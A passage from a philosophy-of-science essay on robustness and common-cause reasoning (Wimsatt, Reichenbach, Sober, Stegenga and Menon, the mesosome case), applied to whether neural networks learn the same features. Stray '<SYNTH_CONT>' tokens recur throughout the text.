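Wimsatt grouped all these cases together, but they are not equally good evidence. Perrin changed the resin in the height experiment, which ruled out an effect peculiar to one resin, but every run relied on the same equation. The helium count did not use that equation. *The Multiple Dimensions of Multiple Determination* (Coko, 2020) uses the term "multiple determination" for establishing one result by several independent procedures. Unlike the changes of resin, the comparison between grains and helium fits this description. Coko prefers the term to "robustness" because it is less technical and closer to what scientists say.

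Agreement among models is a different case. Wimsatt took the word "robust" from the ecologist Richard Levins, who worked with mathematical models of animal and plant populations. Such models always contain simplifications that their makers know are false. Levins recommended studying a problem with several models that share a central biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models all lead to a similar result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. An example of such a result is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broad range of resources.

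Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, use Thomas Schelling's model of segregation to show what is wrong with this slogan. Members of two groups occupy squares on a checkerboard and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even if everyone is content when a third of their neighbours belong to their own group, the board ends up divided into uniform neighbourhoods. A modeller might vary how far people look around them and find that these neighbourhoods still form. That result supports a claim about a real city only if there is reason to think one of the models describes that city correctly, and the variations don't provide such a reason.

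Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made the general objection in 1993. Rival models of one system can't be logically independent, since if one is true the others are false. They also share assumptions, so their agreement may reflect "something common among the frameworks and not something about the world". This makes agreement among models weaker evidence than agreement among measurements, because models could agree in every detail about a species that doesn't exist, while a measurement depends on contact with the thing measured.

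Michael Weisberg replied that there is often separate evidence for the central assumptions of such models and for the mathematics that expresses them. Agreement among the models then helps to show which results follow from these well-supported parts. He and Kenneth Reisman examined the Volterra principle, according to which anything that kills both predators and prey raises the proportion of prey. Biologists had derived it from equations for whole populations, and Weisberg and Reisman also obtained it from simulations that follow individual animals. But Houkes and Vaesen objected in 2012 that when one simulation failed to show the principle, it was discarded for a more sophisticated one. If modellers accept a model only when it agrees with the expected result, that agreement can't count as independent support for the result.

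Weisberg's reply therefore justifies using agreement among models only as a supplement to observation. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, likewise concludes that agreement among models can't confirm an empirical claim without the right indirect support from evidence.

### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Measurements can also agree for the wrong reason. Someone who tends to tick "agree" on questionnaires will score high on any trait measured by how often people tick "agree". Campbell and Fiske (1959) devised a check for this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate every pair of scores. In the invented example below, psychologists measure shyness and irritability with a questionnaire and with ratings by friends. The figures in brackets show how well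 each measure agrees with itself when repeated.

| | Shyness (questionnaire) | Irritability (questionnaire) | Shyness (friends) | Irritability (friends) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shyness (questionnaire) | (0.90) | | | |
| Irritability (questionnaire) | 0.30 | (0.88) | | |
| Shyness (friends) | 0.60 | 0.12 | (0.85) | |
| Irritability (friends) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | (0.87) |

The two methods should agree about the same trait, which Campbell and Fiske call convergent validity. Here they do, with correlations of 0.60 for shyness and 0.55 for irritability. For discriminant validity, these correlations should also be higher than those between different traits, whether the scores come from different methods (0.10 and 0.12) or the same one (0.30 and 0.25). With three or more traits, the pattern of correlations among the traits should also be similar whichever methods produce the scores.

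If all six correlations between different measures were 0.60, the two shyness scores would agree as well as they do now. But they would agree equally well with the irritability scores, so nobody could tell whether they measured shyness or something else, such as a general tendency to give or receive bad ratings.

Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed this check. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while ratings and word-association scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The children may have based all four ratings on one overall impression of each classmate.

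The same check would help with Olah and his colleagues' worry about confusing fur detectors with dog-body detectors. A strong correlation between curve detectors in two networks is more informative if each correlates much more weakly with the other network's line and corner detectors.

Campbell and Fiske also point out that independence is a matter of degree. Agreement between two very similar methods shows that a measure is reliable, meaning that repeating it gives the same result, while agreement between two very different methods is evidence that the measure captures what researchers think it does. Comparing networks that differ only in their random seed is close to using two very similar methods.

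### What Wimsatt conceded

In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, Wimsatt (1994) offered robustness as a criterion for what is real, while allowing that nothing guarantees freedom from error. He later accepted that this commits him to degrees of reality, since scientists can detect some things in more ways than others, and some of those ways are more reliable. He also accepted that further evidence can overturn a claim of robustness, because methods that look independent may all fail under the same conditions.

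His 1981 paper already contained a detailed example of such a failure, which he called pseudo-robustness. In group selection, a trait can spread because groups that have it do better than other groups, even if it harms the individuals that carry it. Most leading theorists at the time thought group selection rarely mattered, and nearly all the mathematical models supported them. The biologist Michael Wade then tested it on flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm opposing individual selection under a wide range of conditions.

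Wade went back to the twelve models to find out why they had been wrong. Five unrealistic assumptions were common among them, and each made group selection look weaker. Every model included at least three of them, and five models included all five. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although differences in reproduction have much more effect on selection. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so prejudice against it can't be the whole explanation. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals.

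The case counts against using the number of separate research teams as a measure of independence. The models had different authors with different opinions, and most of their simplifications differed. Their agreement was misleading because they shared a few assumptions, which nobody looked for until an experiment prompted the search.

Wimsatt also warns that people tend to credit even a robust object with more than it explains. A gene may be real, for instance, while the cause of some behaviour lies in the larger system that contains it.

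### Eronen's defence

Many philosophers reject the idea that some things are more real than others. The Higgs boson was no less real than the electron because physicists had fewer ways to detect it. Eronen, in *Robustness and Reality*, avoids this problem by applying degrees to our justification for believing in a thing rather than to its reality. On this view, scientists are justified in believing in a thing to the extent that they can detect it, measure it, derive it, produce it or use it in explanations in a variety of independent ways.

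Eronen illustrates this with a discovery about the eye. In 1969 Horace Barlow and William Levick were recording from hundreds of cells in the retinas of cats when they found three that responded slowly and whose activity rose steadily with the brightness of the light. With only three examples, they thought it "obviously risky" to call them a separate type. Decades later, other researchers discovered rare retinal cells that contain a light-sensitive pigment called melanopsin and respond to light even when signals from the ordinary light receptors are blocked. These cells are also slow, and their activity rises steadily with brightness, so Barlow and Levick had very probably recorded from the same kind of cell. Scientists can now study these cells by staining the pigment, recording electrical activity or disabling genes. The cells also help to explain how the body's clock follows day and night.

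The account covers only objects, properties and phenomena, and sets aside agreement among models. Eronen drops "definable" from Wimsatt's list of ways to access a thing, because having many definitions of a gene doesn't make genes any better established. The same goes for competing definitions of a network feature. Each method must also be at least minimally reliable. For a yes-or-no question, adding methods that are wrong more than half the time doesn't make the answer more trustworthy.

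On this account, robustness is sufficient but not necessary for justification. Scientists who have only one way to detect something may still be justified in believing in it if the method is extremely reliable. Eronen can therefore accept many of the cases cited by critics of robustness, in which one good method was enough.

### Hudson's objection

Robert Hudson, who thought that Perrin's conclusion rested mainly on his height experiment, denies that agreement among methods has any special value. His book *Seeing Things*, reviewed in *Robustness analysis versus reliable process reasoning* (Lisciandra, 2014), argues this using episodes from physics and biology. He thinks scientists become confident in a result by showing that a particular method is reliable. He had argued earlier that research groups searching for dark-matter particles defended their results by ruling out sources of error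 in their own experiments, rather than by using as many different methods as they could.

Hudson (2026) adds in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* that once scientists have a reliable method, it makes little sense to confirm the same result with a worse one. But they first need to know that the method is reliable. Campbell observed that psychologists often have "only other invalid measures against which to validate our tests". Comparing imperfect methods may then be the best available check on any of them. Hudson's position is much stronger where a method can be tested on samples with known properties.

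Hudson also thinks the usual argument from probability proves too much. The argument assumes that each method is right more often than chance and that, given whether the claim is true, one method's result provides no information about another's. He argues that a slightly altered repeat of an experiment meets both conditions. Repeating one experiment often enough would then provide as much support as using many different ones.

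However, repeats often fail the second condition. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, its first reading helps predict its second, even for someone who already knows the true temperature. A different kind of thermometer is useful because it is less likely to have the same fault. Hudson acknowledges that shared causes can produce agreement, but doubts that existing formal accounts of independence solve the problem.

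His examples of agreement on a falsehood raise a different difficulty. Ten witnesses report the same licence plate, but the driver has a device that displays false characters. The witnesses accurately report what the plate displayed, but it isn't the car's real number. Their agreement is evidence that the reports have a common source, but it doesn't show what that source is. Different evidence, such as the number stamped on the engine, could expose the trick.

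A greater variety of methods would not help with another of his examples, an invented category of all horses and dogs. Genetic tests, visible features and expert opinion could all agree on whether an animal belongs to it, although horses and dogs don't form a single natural kind. The mistake would be in the category itself, which every method would apply correctly. Similarly, several methods might agree on which inputs fit a feature's label even if the network doesn't treat those inputs as one kind of thing.

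Hudson would use different methods to discover different properties of an object. If something tastes sweet, is crunchy and is white inside, it is probably an apple. He calls this a coherence argument, and it fits much of Eronen's retina case, in which staining shows that the cells contain melanopsin and electrical recording shows how they respond to light.

But someone who reasons this way must already know that the methods are examining the same object. Otherwise the sweet thing and the crunchy thing could be two different objects. Scientists could connect the 1969 recordings of retinal cells with the later discovery because both found cells that were rare, slow and more active in brighter light. They needed that agreement before they could combine the findings into one description.

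## Reasoning from agreement to a common cause

Anyone who inferred that the ten witnesses' reports of the wrong licence plate had a single source would have been right. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to specify when such an inference is justified. In *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956, he wrote that "if an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause". Hofer-Szabó, in *The Common Cause Principle*, quotes this line with Reichenbach's example of two lamps that go out at the same moment. Two bulbs rarely burn out together, so people look for a blown fuse.

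### Correlation and screening off

Two events $A$ and $B$ are positively correlated if they occur together more often than chance allows:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) > P(A) \times P(B)$$

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the principle allows three explanations of a correlation. Either $A$ causes $B$, or $B$ causes $A$, or some earlier event $C$ causes both. A common cause $C$ makes each of the two events more probable, and it also satisfies

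$$P(A \text{ and } B \mid C) = P(A \mid C) \times P(B \mid C)$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The same equation must hold when $C$ does not occur. Reichenbach's term for this is that $C$ screens off $A$ from $B$. Once someone knows whether $C$ happened, learning about $A$ tells them nothing more about $B$.

Suppose two students hand in the same essay. For one topic in ten, a website that every student knows has a finished essay. When it does, each student copies the essay with probability 0.5, without consulting the other. When it doesn't, nobody will happen to write that essay word for word. So each student hands in the website's essay with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If one student handing it in were unrelated to the other doing so, both would hand it in with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The actual probability is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, ten times as high.

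A teacher who doesn't know whether the essay is online gives the second student a 0.05 chance of handing it in, and raises that to 0.5 after seeing the first student's copy. A teacher who already knows that the essay is online puts the chance at 0.5 both before and after seeing that copy, so the website screens off one student's essay from the other's.

This changes if the students are friends who search together and agree on what to copy. Their agreement is then a further common cause, so even a teacher who knows about the website can be almost certain of the second copy after seeing the first. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also titled *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, has a similar case with two commuters who don't know each other. Both tend to skip the 8 a.m. train if it is full or if it has no dining car. Knowing that the train is full does not remove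 the correlation between their choices, since the dining car still affects both. Someone can treat the choices as independent only if they know both whether the train is full and whether it has a dining car.

A factor can also screen off two events from each other without being their common cause. For example, if $A$ causes $C$ and $C$ causes $B$, then $C$ screens off $A$ from $B$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns against treating the conditions as a definition of a common cause, because they are neither necessary nor sufficient.

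### Correlations without a common cause

Elliott Sober, who had criticised arguments from agreement among models, also produced the best-known counterexample to Reichenbach's principle. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries. In his eight-year illustration, both are below their averages for the first four years and above them for the last four. Each is therefore above average half the time, and both are above average together half the time, rather than the quarter expected by chance. Sober argues in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* that no common cause is needed, since the two quantities rise for separate reasons.

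San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, a reassessment that shares its main title with Sober's paper, describes two replies to Sober. Kevin Hoover distinguishes an association in a sample from a correlation in the process that produced it, and thinks Sober has shown only an association. Daniel Steel attributes the pattern to mixing early and late periods, and the two quantities may be unrelated within each period. The view in the 2020 encyclopedia entry is close to Hoover's. A high sea level this year makes a high one next year likely, so eight years of measurements are not eight independent draws from one distribution. But the entry also points out that excluding every series of this kind would exclude many of the ordinary cases that made the principle attractive, such as illness, which lasts for more than a day.

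The same mistake is easy to make when studying networks during training. An image classifier and a chess program both improve as they train, so their scores at successive stages would correlate strongly even if the two shared no data, design or task.

A different kind of exception arises when the two events overlap. If darts land at random on a board and region $A$ lies inside region $B$, every hit on $A$ is also a hit on $B$, so geometry alone makes the two correlated. Similarly, a dog detector in one network and an animal detector in another will often respond together simply because every dog is an animal.

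Quantum physics provides the hardest exceptions. Physicists can prepare two particles so that measurements of their spin along the same direction always give opposite results. The particles' earlier quantum state does not screen off one result from the other, and on very plausible assumptions no hidden factor could do so either. This mattered to the debate about scientific realism. Sober recounts in *Common Cause Explanation* that Wesley Salmon had used a probabilistic version of Reichenbach's principle to defend realism, and that van Fraassen objected to it. Such effects are unlikely to matter for two networks trained on ordinary computers. Still, the exceptions show that a correlation is a reason to look for a common cause but does not guarantee one.

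### Sober's comparison of likelihoods

Sober would replace "there must exist a common cause" with a comparison. How probable is the match if the two events have a common cause, and how probable is it if they have separate causes? Let $p$ be the probability that a cause is present. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities of the two effects when it is present, and $a$ and $b$ their probabilities when it is absent. With one shared cause, both effects occur with probability

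$$xyp + ab(1-p)$$

If each effect has its own cause, and all the numbers stay the same, the probability is

$$[xp + a(1-p)] \times [yp + b(1-p)]$$

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves $p(1-p)(x-a)(y-b)$. The difference is positive whenever the cause raises the probability of both effects and is neither certain nor impossible. Under these assumptions, a match always favours a common cause.

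Agreement may not favour a common cause by much. In an example of Reichenbach's, the leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company eat together, and both sometimes fall ill. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is tainted with probability 0.1, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is and 0.1 if it isn't. Both are then ill with probability 0.073. If they ate separately, at equal risk, the probability would be 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.029. Finding both of them ill is therefore about 2.5 times as probable if they share their meals. Even if they are known to share meals, bad food may not be the explanation on a given night. The probability that it was tainted is 0.064 / 0.073, or 88%, and in the remaining cases both actors fell ill for other reasons.

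Some similarities are stronger evidence of a common cause than others. In *Ockham's Razors*, Sober illustrates this with the two students. If both essays misspell the same word in the same way, that is strong evidence of copying. If both are divided into paragraphs, that is almost no evidence, because students who work alone do that too. Similarly, Darwin called useful similarities "almost valueless" as evidence of shared descent, since unrelated animals can adapt to similar conditions. Sharks and dolphins, for example, both have streamlined bodies because that shape suits fast swimming. In *Common Ancestry*, Sober (2024) therefore rates useful similarities as weaker evidence of a common ancestor than neutral or harmful ones.

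If two networks shared a useless quirk, such as a neuron that responds to one photo agency's watermark, that would be excellent evidence that both had learned from the same set of photographs. A shared useful feature, such as a curve detector, is weaker evidence of a common history. It may instead reflect the problem both networks had to solve, much as sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both swim. A realist about features needs networks to agree on useful features, but that kind of agreement has the most possible explanations.

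Sober's result also depends on background assumptions. One is that the shared cause and the separate causes are equally strong. Students who had copied together might deliberately make their essays differ, in which case an exact match would be evidence against copying.

### The coincidence calculation

When several methods give the same result, the hypothesis that each result has a separate cause can look very unlikely. If $n$ independent accidents each have probability $q$, they all happen with probability $q^n$, which is the rule Wimsatt used for independent mistakes.

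A small probability proves nothing alone, because the result might be improbable on the other hypothesis as well. The relevant number is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis $H$ is true divided by its probability if $H$ is false. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, set out an argument of Sober's for multiplying these ratios. If the truth or falsity of $H$ screens off the results $E_1$ and $E_2$ from each other, then

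$$\frac{P(E_1 \text{ and } E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \text{ and } E_2 \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The odds on $H$ after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Suppose $H$ starts with a probability of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19, and each method gives the result with probability 0.8 if $H$ is true and 0.1 if it is false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 8.

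| Methods that agree | Probability if $H$ is false | Probability if $H$ is true | Likelihood ratio | Probability of $H$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 64 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.512 | 512 | 0.96 |

Agreement among three mediocre but independent methods turns an unlikely hypothesis into a probable one. Arguments from agreement, including Salmon's reading of Perrin, get most of their appeal from calculations like this.

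Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the results are independent given that $H$ is true and also given that it is false. This condition is Reichenbach's screening off, with the truth of $H$ in place of the common cause. Multiplying the ratios therefore assumes that nothing except $H$ connects the results, and repeats of one experiment often fail to meet that assumption.

Chance agreement is also less likely on a result that someone named in advance. If three independent methods each pick one of ten results at random, they all pick the named result with probability 0.001, but they agree on some result with probability 0.01. Researchers who search two networks for any matching features are accepting agreement on any result, and with thousands of neurons to compare, they should expect some good matches by chance.

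An example from Sober shows how the calculation can fail completely. Susan visits a lake on seven days and sees a red sailboat each time. A tenth of the lake's sailboats are red. Her sightings had a probability of 0.1 if there was one boat all week, and 0.1⁷, or one in ten million, if there were seven different boats. The sightings are therefore a million times more probable if there was one boat. But if the hypotheses are instead one *red* boat and seven *red* boats, the sightings are certain under both and favor neither. Likewise, agreement among seven networks is surprising under the separate-causes hypothesis only if each could easily have learned something else.

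### The cause that agreement leaves unnamed

Nancy Cartwright argued that Perrin's results could not all be artefacts. In reply, Mayo's *Cartwright, Causality, and Coincidence* (1986) accepts that their agreement excludes chance but denies that it identifies a cause. Mayo compares the agreement to a halo around someone's head in a photograph. If the halo keeps appearing with different cameras and laboratories, and with precautions against fraud, it is not due to a pinhole in one film box. It could still come from a well-placed mirror, a stained-glass window or, for people who believe in them, the sitter's psychic powers. Scientists before Perrin already had similar estimates of the size of molecules, and some took them as a sign that forces between molecules, not random collisions, drove Brownian movement.

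Mayo's remedy is severe testing, which requires the evidence to be probable if the proposed cause is at work and very improbable under each alternative. Agreement usually meets the first condition, but showing that it meets the second requires experiments designed to distinguish the proposed cause from those specific alternatives.

San Pedro discusses a theorem of Hofer-Szabó and colleagues that any finite set of correlations in a classical probability model can be given common causes, if necessary by adding events that the model left out. Because a screening-off factor can always be constructed mathematically, saying that some common cause explains why networks agree, without specifying the cause, explains very little.

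The pattern of agreement can narrow down what the common cause is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on Ockham's razor distinguishes whether a common cause exists from what it is, using young children as an example. At around 18 months, children begin to sort objects into groups, and at about the same time they start asking for the names of everything. They also begin to solve puzzles about hidden objects at around the time they start to use the word "gone" for things that disappear. Each pair of changes seems to have a common cause. The changes are correlated within each pair but not between pairs, whereas a general improvement in memory or attention should make all four arrive together. This suggests a separate new way of thinking behind each pair, though the correlations alone don't show what those ways of thinking are.

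### What could make networks agree

When neurons in two networks respond to the same photographs, the photographs are an obvious common cause of their activity. Screening off is a way to check what the neurons share. If both detect only curves, then among photographs with the same curves, one neuron's activity should not help predict the other's. If it does, perhaps because both also respond to the same patches of fur, "curve" does not fully describe what they have in common.

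The convergence argument instead concerns why both networks acquired such a neuron. At least five causes could explain this. For each, the table shows the result to expect if it alone is responsible and researchers change only that cause.

| Candidate cause | What researchers would change | What should happen if it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Structure in the world | Use data from an artificial world that lacks the structure | Networks stop learning the feature |
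| Training data | Give each network a dataset collected in a different way from the same world | Agreement falls |
| Architecture | Give the networks different arrangements of layers | Agreement falls |
| Training objective | Set the networks different tasks on the same inputs | Agreement falls |
| Comparison tool | Examine the same networks by another method | The reported agreement falls, although the networks are unchanged |

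The first two candidates are hard to separate, because a network learns about the world mainly through its training data. Photographers tend to put the main object in the middle of the picture. Networks trained on their photographs might all learn features that respond mostly to the middle, which would reflect the photographers' habit rather than a fact about dogs or cars. To test this, researchers could train networks on new pictures from a camera that nobody aims. A feature should still appear in these networks if it comes from the structure of the objects, but not if it comes from the photographers' habit.

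Training even a thousand networks on the old pictures would not show whether they had learned a fact about the world or a peculiarity of those pictures. The encyclopedia describes a successor to Reichenbach's principle, the causal Markov condition, under which, once a thing's direct causes are fixed, it is statistically independent of everything except its effects. So once the dataset and the design of the networks are fixed, the world makes no further difference to what they learn.

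If the architecture causes the agreement, networks of one design should still agree when they learn from unrelated data. Engineers often choose a design because it suits the inputs, so the design may also reflect some knowledge of the world. The training objective affects which properties are worth representing. A network that has to name the animal in a picture can ignore the background, while one that has to fill in missing parts of the picture cannot. If the objective causes the agreement, two networks that name animals should resemble each other more than either resembles the one that fills in missing parts.

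Unlike the other four, the comparison tool can create the appearance of agreement without affecting the networks. A sparse autoencoder could do this through its built-in bias toward few directions. One check is to apply the tool to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. If agreement is nearly as high there, the agreement among trained networks is not evidence that they learned the same things.

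Changing one factor at a time works well only if one factor is responsible. Like the two commuters, networks may respond to several common causes, and removing one will leave the correlation produced by the others. If the dataset and the architecture would each be enough to produce a feature, changing either one alone has no effect, and researchers might wrongly conclude that neither matters. They would have to change both to see an effect.

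Comparisons between networks often change several factors at once. A network that learns from text usually differs from one that learns from images in its data, its objective and some of its design, so if agreement falls, nobody can tell which difference was responsible. Agreement that survives these changes is more informative, because no single dataset, objective or design can fully explain it. The remaining possible explanations are the structure of the world, whatever the networks still have in common, and the tool that compared them.

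## What makes lines of evidence independent

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if nothing except the hypothesis connects the results. Scientists rarely know the probabilities needed to check this, so they usually rely on something easier to see, such as whether two methods use different instruments, materials or theories. Stegenga and Menon show that two methods can differ in all these ways and still give results that are connected by something other than the hypothesis.

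### Two meanings of independence

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that biologists can trust a structure that appears under different kinds of microscope, because the microscopes rely on "unrelated chunks of physics". Sylvia Culp similarly required that the techniques not all use the same theory to interpret their data. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence, meaning that the methods depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. Philosophers usually describe it as something two microscopes either have or lack, whatever biologists use them to study.

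Conditional probabilistic independence always concerns a particular hypothesis. Two results have it if each makes the hypothesis more probable and, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result does not change the probability of the other. A newspaper and a radio station that cover the same baseball game will nearly always report the same score, but this correlation does not make their reports poor evidence. If we know the real score, a mistake in the newspaper is no reason to expect one on the radio, unless both got the score from the same agency.

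Stegenga and Menon prove that two results that meet this condition support the hypothesis more strongly together than either does alone. Ontic independence does not guarantee this stronger support.

### Paths in a diagram

To show why, they draw Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from each claim to whatever it makes more or less probable. Suppose the hypothesis is that a bacterium contains a certain structure. If it does, dark loops should appear in thin slices of the cell, and a dye should collect in particular spots. An arrow runs from the hypothesis to each of these consequences, and another from each consequence to what an observer records. The records also depend on background assumptions, such as the dye sticking only to membranes, and each assumption has an arrow to the record it affects.

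In the ideal diagram, the only path between the two records runs through the hypothesis, so the records are independent once we fix whether the hypothesis is true. If both records also depend on the same assumption, a second path connects them through that assumption. Fixing whether the hypothesis is true does not close this path, and a mistake in the assumption could produce both records.

Stegenga and Menon argue that methods can meet this standard even though almost any two share some theory, because only doubtful shared assumptions undermine independence. Two microscopes may both rely on the wave theory of light, but physicists have confirmed that theory so thoroughly that its failure is not a serious explanation of why the microscopes agree. The diagram can therefore omit assumptions that are practically certain.

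### Two clues that point the other way together

Removing every doubtful shared assumption still isn't enough. In an example from Stegenga and Menon, a detective knows that half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, a place in California. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood on the victim. The tests on the hair and the blood share no doubtful assumption, and the detective finds the following among the suspects:

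| | Suspects from La Jolla | Other suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 60% | 40% |
| Type A blood | 60% | 40% |
| Both | 20% | 40% |

Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, but the two together lower it to 33%, because twice as many other suspects as La Jolla suspects have both traits. If the traits had been independent within each group, 36% of the La Jolla suspects and 16% of the others would have had both, and the two clues together would have raised the probability to 69%.

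Both tests work properly, but the traits they detect are connected in the suspects themselves, since those from La Jolla who have one trait tend not to have the other. In the diagram, an arrow directly joins the two consequences of the hypothesis, so they remain connected even when the hypothesis is held fixed.

Their second example involves a patient and two drugs. Each drug helps people with the patient's illness, so a nurse's report that the patient is taking the first makes survival more likely, and so does a machine's reading that the patient is taking the second. But the drugs react to form a lethal toxin, so the two reports together make survival less likely. The arrows run from both drugs to the hypothesis that the patient will live, so conditioning on the hypothesis opens a path between the drugs instead of closing one. A doctor who knows that the patient survived and took the first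 drug has reason to think that the patient did not take the second.

Stegenga and Menon admit that these examples are contrived and don't claim that such cases are common in science. One could object that drugs that react with each other were never independent, but this makes independence depend on the hypothesis and the causal details of the case, as it already does in the probabilistic definition. A researcher would have to know those details before trusting the multiplication, and a complicated experiment has many of them.

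They also think agreement supports a hypothesis less than many philosophers have assumed. Even when the condition holds, the proof shows only that agreement makes a hypothesis more probable than one result would, not that the hypothesis becomes probable enough to justify realism about what it describes.

### The bacterial structure that wasn't there

Shared assumptions are a much more common problem, and philosophers' usual example is the mesosome. In the mid-twentieth century, biologists knew very little about the inside of bacteria, which are too small to show much detail under a light microscope. Electron microscopes could show more, but biologists first had to preserve the cells with chemicals (fixation) and cut them into extremely thin slices. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls that better fixation and slicing methods, published in 1958, made the images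 reproducible and led to many new findings.

George Chapman and James Hillier described folded bodies of membrane in bacteria in 1953, and in 1960 Philip Fitz-James named them mesosomes after seeing one in the middle of a *Bacillus* cell. According to Stegenga and Menon, Fitz-James used several fixation techniques, saw the structures under both electron and light microscopes, and claimed to see them in living bacteria with a special stain. He argued explicitly that this agreement showed they were real. Biochemists later purified and tested mesosomes, using several species of bacteria.

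Mesosomes also seemed to have a function. Woutera van Iterson, who led the electron microscopy laboratory in Amsterdam where Nanninga worked, thought they might be the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, which supply energy in the cells of animals and plants. Other biologists wanted to know how a bacterium separates its two copies of DNA before dividing, and in many images the DNA touched a mesosome. Antoinette Ryter's series of slices through *Bacillus subtilis* led to a model in which the mesosome anchors the DNA to the cell membrane and then splits in two, with each half carrying one copy of the DNA.

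Around 1967 Nanninga began to study the same species with a technique that needs no chemical fixation. He froze living cells, broke them open in a vacuum and coated the broken surface with metal to make a replica for the microscope. Other researchers had found that yeast cells frozen this way could resume growing when thawed, so the replicas showed cells that had been alive. Nanninga found no mesosomes in the unfixed bacteria, but they appeared when he fixed the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing. *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a recollection by someone who trained in the same laboratory, describes the same result.

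Nanninga concluded that mesosomes might be artefacts of preparation. He met "disbelief and sometimes outspoken hostility" at conferences, and he ended his 1971 paper by warning only that some care was needed, which understated his view. Hudson (2003), in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology*, dates the retraction of the discovery to the late 1970s and early 1980s.

The two kinds of microscope were independent in Hacking's sense, but the specimens had been prepared in the same way. Stegenga and Menon blame this shared preparation and call the case pseudo-robustness, Wimsatt's term for agreement that comes from a common fault. Their explanation fits the stained living cells less well, because those had presumably not been fixed, so that observation must have been misleading for a different reason. Some results had also conflicted, which the researchers attributed to differences between experiments.

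The images showed real membranes that had been disturbed, and the mistake was to think that healthy cells contain a separate organelle made of them. Microscopists still see similar structures in bacteria harmed by antibiotics. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont of the Asian Citrus Psyllid* reports them in many *B. subtilis* cells treated with a toxic compound, but not conspicuously in untreated cells. An interpretability tool could similarly mislead researchers if it turned real patterns of activation into features that the network doesn't have.

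A conclusion can still be true when the lines of evidence for it share a weak point. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty used six kinds of test to argue that genes consist of DNA. They had purified a substance that passes hereditary traits from one strain of bacteria to another. Its chemical composition, molecular weight, absorption of ultraviolet light and movement in an electric field all matched DNA. An enzyme that breaks down DNA destroyed the substance's activity, while enzymes that break down protein or RNA, a related molecule, had no effect.

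Critics replied that every test relied on the same purified sample. It could have contained up to 5% protein without anyone detecting it, and that protein might have been the active ingredient. Several of the tests measured properties of the whole sample, which such a small impurity would hardly have changed. The critics were right about this weakness in the tests, although biologists later accepted that the substance was DNA.

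### What a shared error does to the numbers

A simple calculation shows how much damage a shared error can do. Suppose that methods always detect an entity if it is real. If it isn't real, there is a probability $s$ that a shared error makes them all report it anyway. Otherwise each method has a separate probability $q$ of reporting it by mistake. The probability that $n$ methods agree on an entity that doesn't exist is then $s + (1-s)q^n$, so the likelihood ratio is

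$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)q^n}$$

The table uses invented numbers, with $q = 0.1$ and a hypothesis that starts with a probability of 0.05.

| Methods that agree | Likelihood ratio if $s = 0$ | Probability afterwards | Likelihood ratio if $s = 0.05$ | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.34 | 6.9 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.84 | 16.8 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.98 | 19.6 | 0.51 |
| Unlimited | No limit | Approaches 1 | Approaches 20 | Approaches 0.51 |

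A 5% chance of a shared error ($s = 0.05$) barely matters for one method, but with three methods it reduces the likelihood ratio from 1,000 to less than 20. Adding more methods cannot raise the ratio above $1/s$, which is 20 here, because separate mistakes are already so unlikely that nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the shared error. Reducing $s$ to 0.01 would help far more, because two methods would then give a ratio of about 50.

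This also lets us quantify the claim that a well-established assumption is harmless. If the assumption has a one in a million chance of failing in a way that produces false agreement, the likelihood ratio is limited to a million, which few experiments would approach. If the chance is one in twenty, the limit is twenty, and it matters almost immediately. The relevant probability is that of a failure that produces this particular agreement, since an assumption could be false, even obviously so, without making the methods any more likely to agree.

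For methods that estimate a quantity, statisticians use a related formula. If $n$ estimates are equally precise, and the errors of any two have a correlation $r$, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

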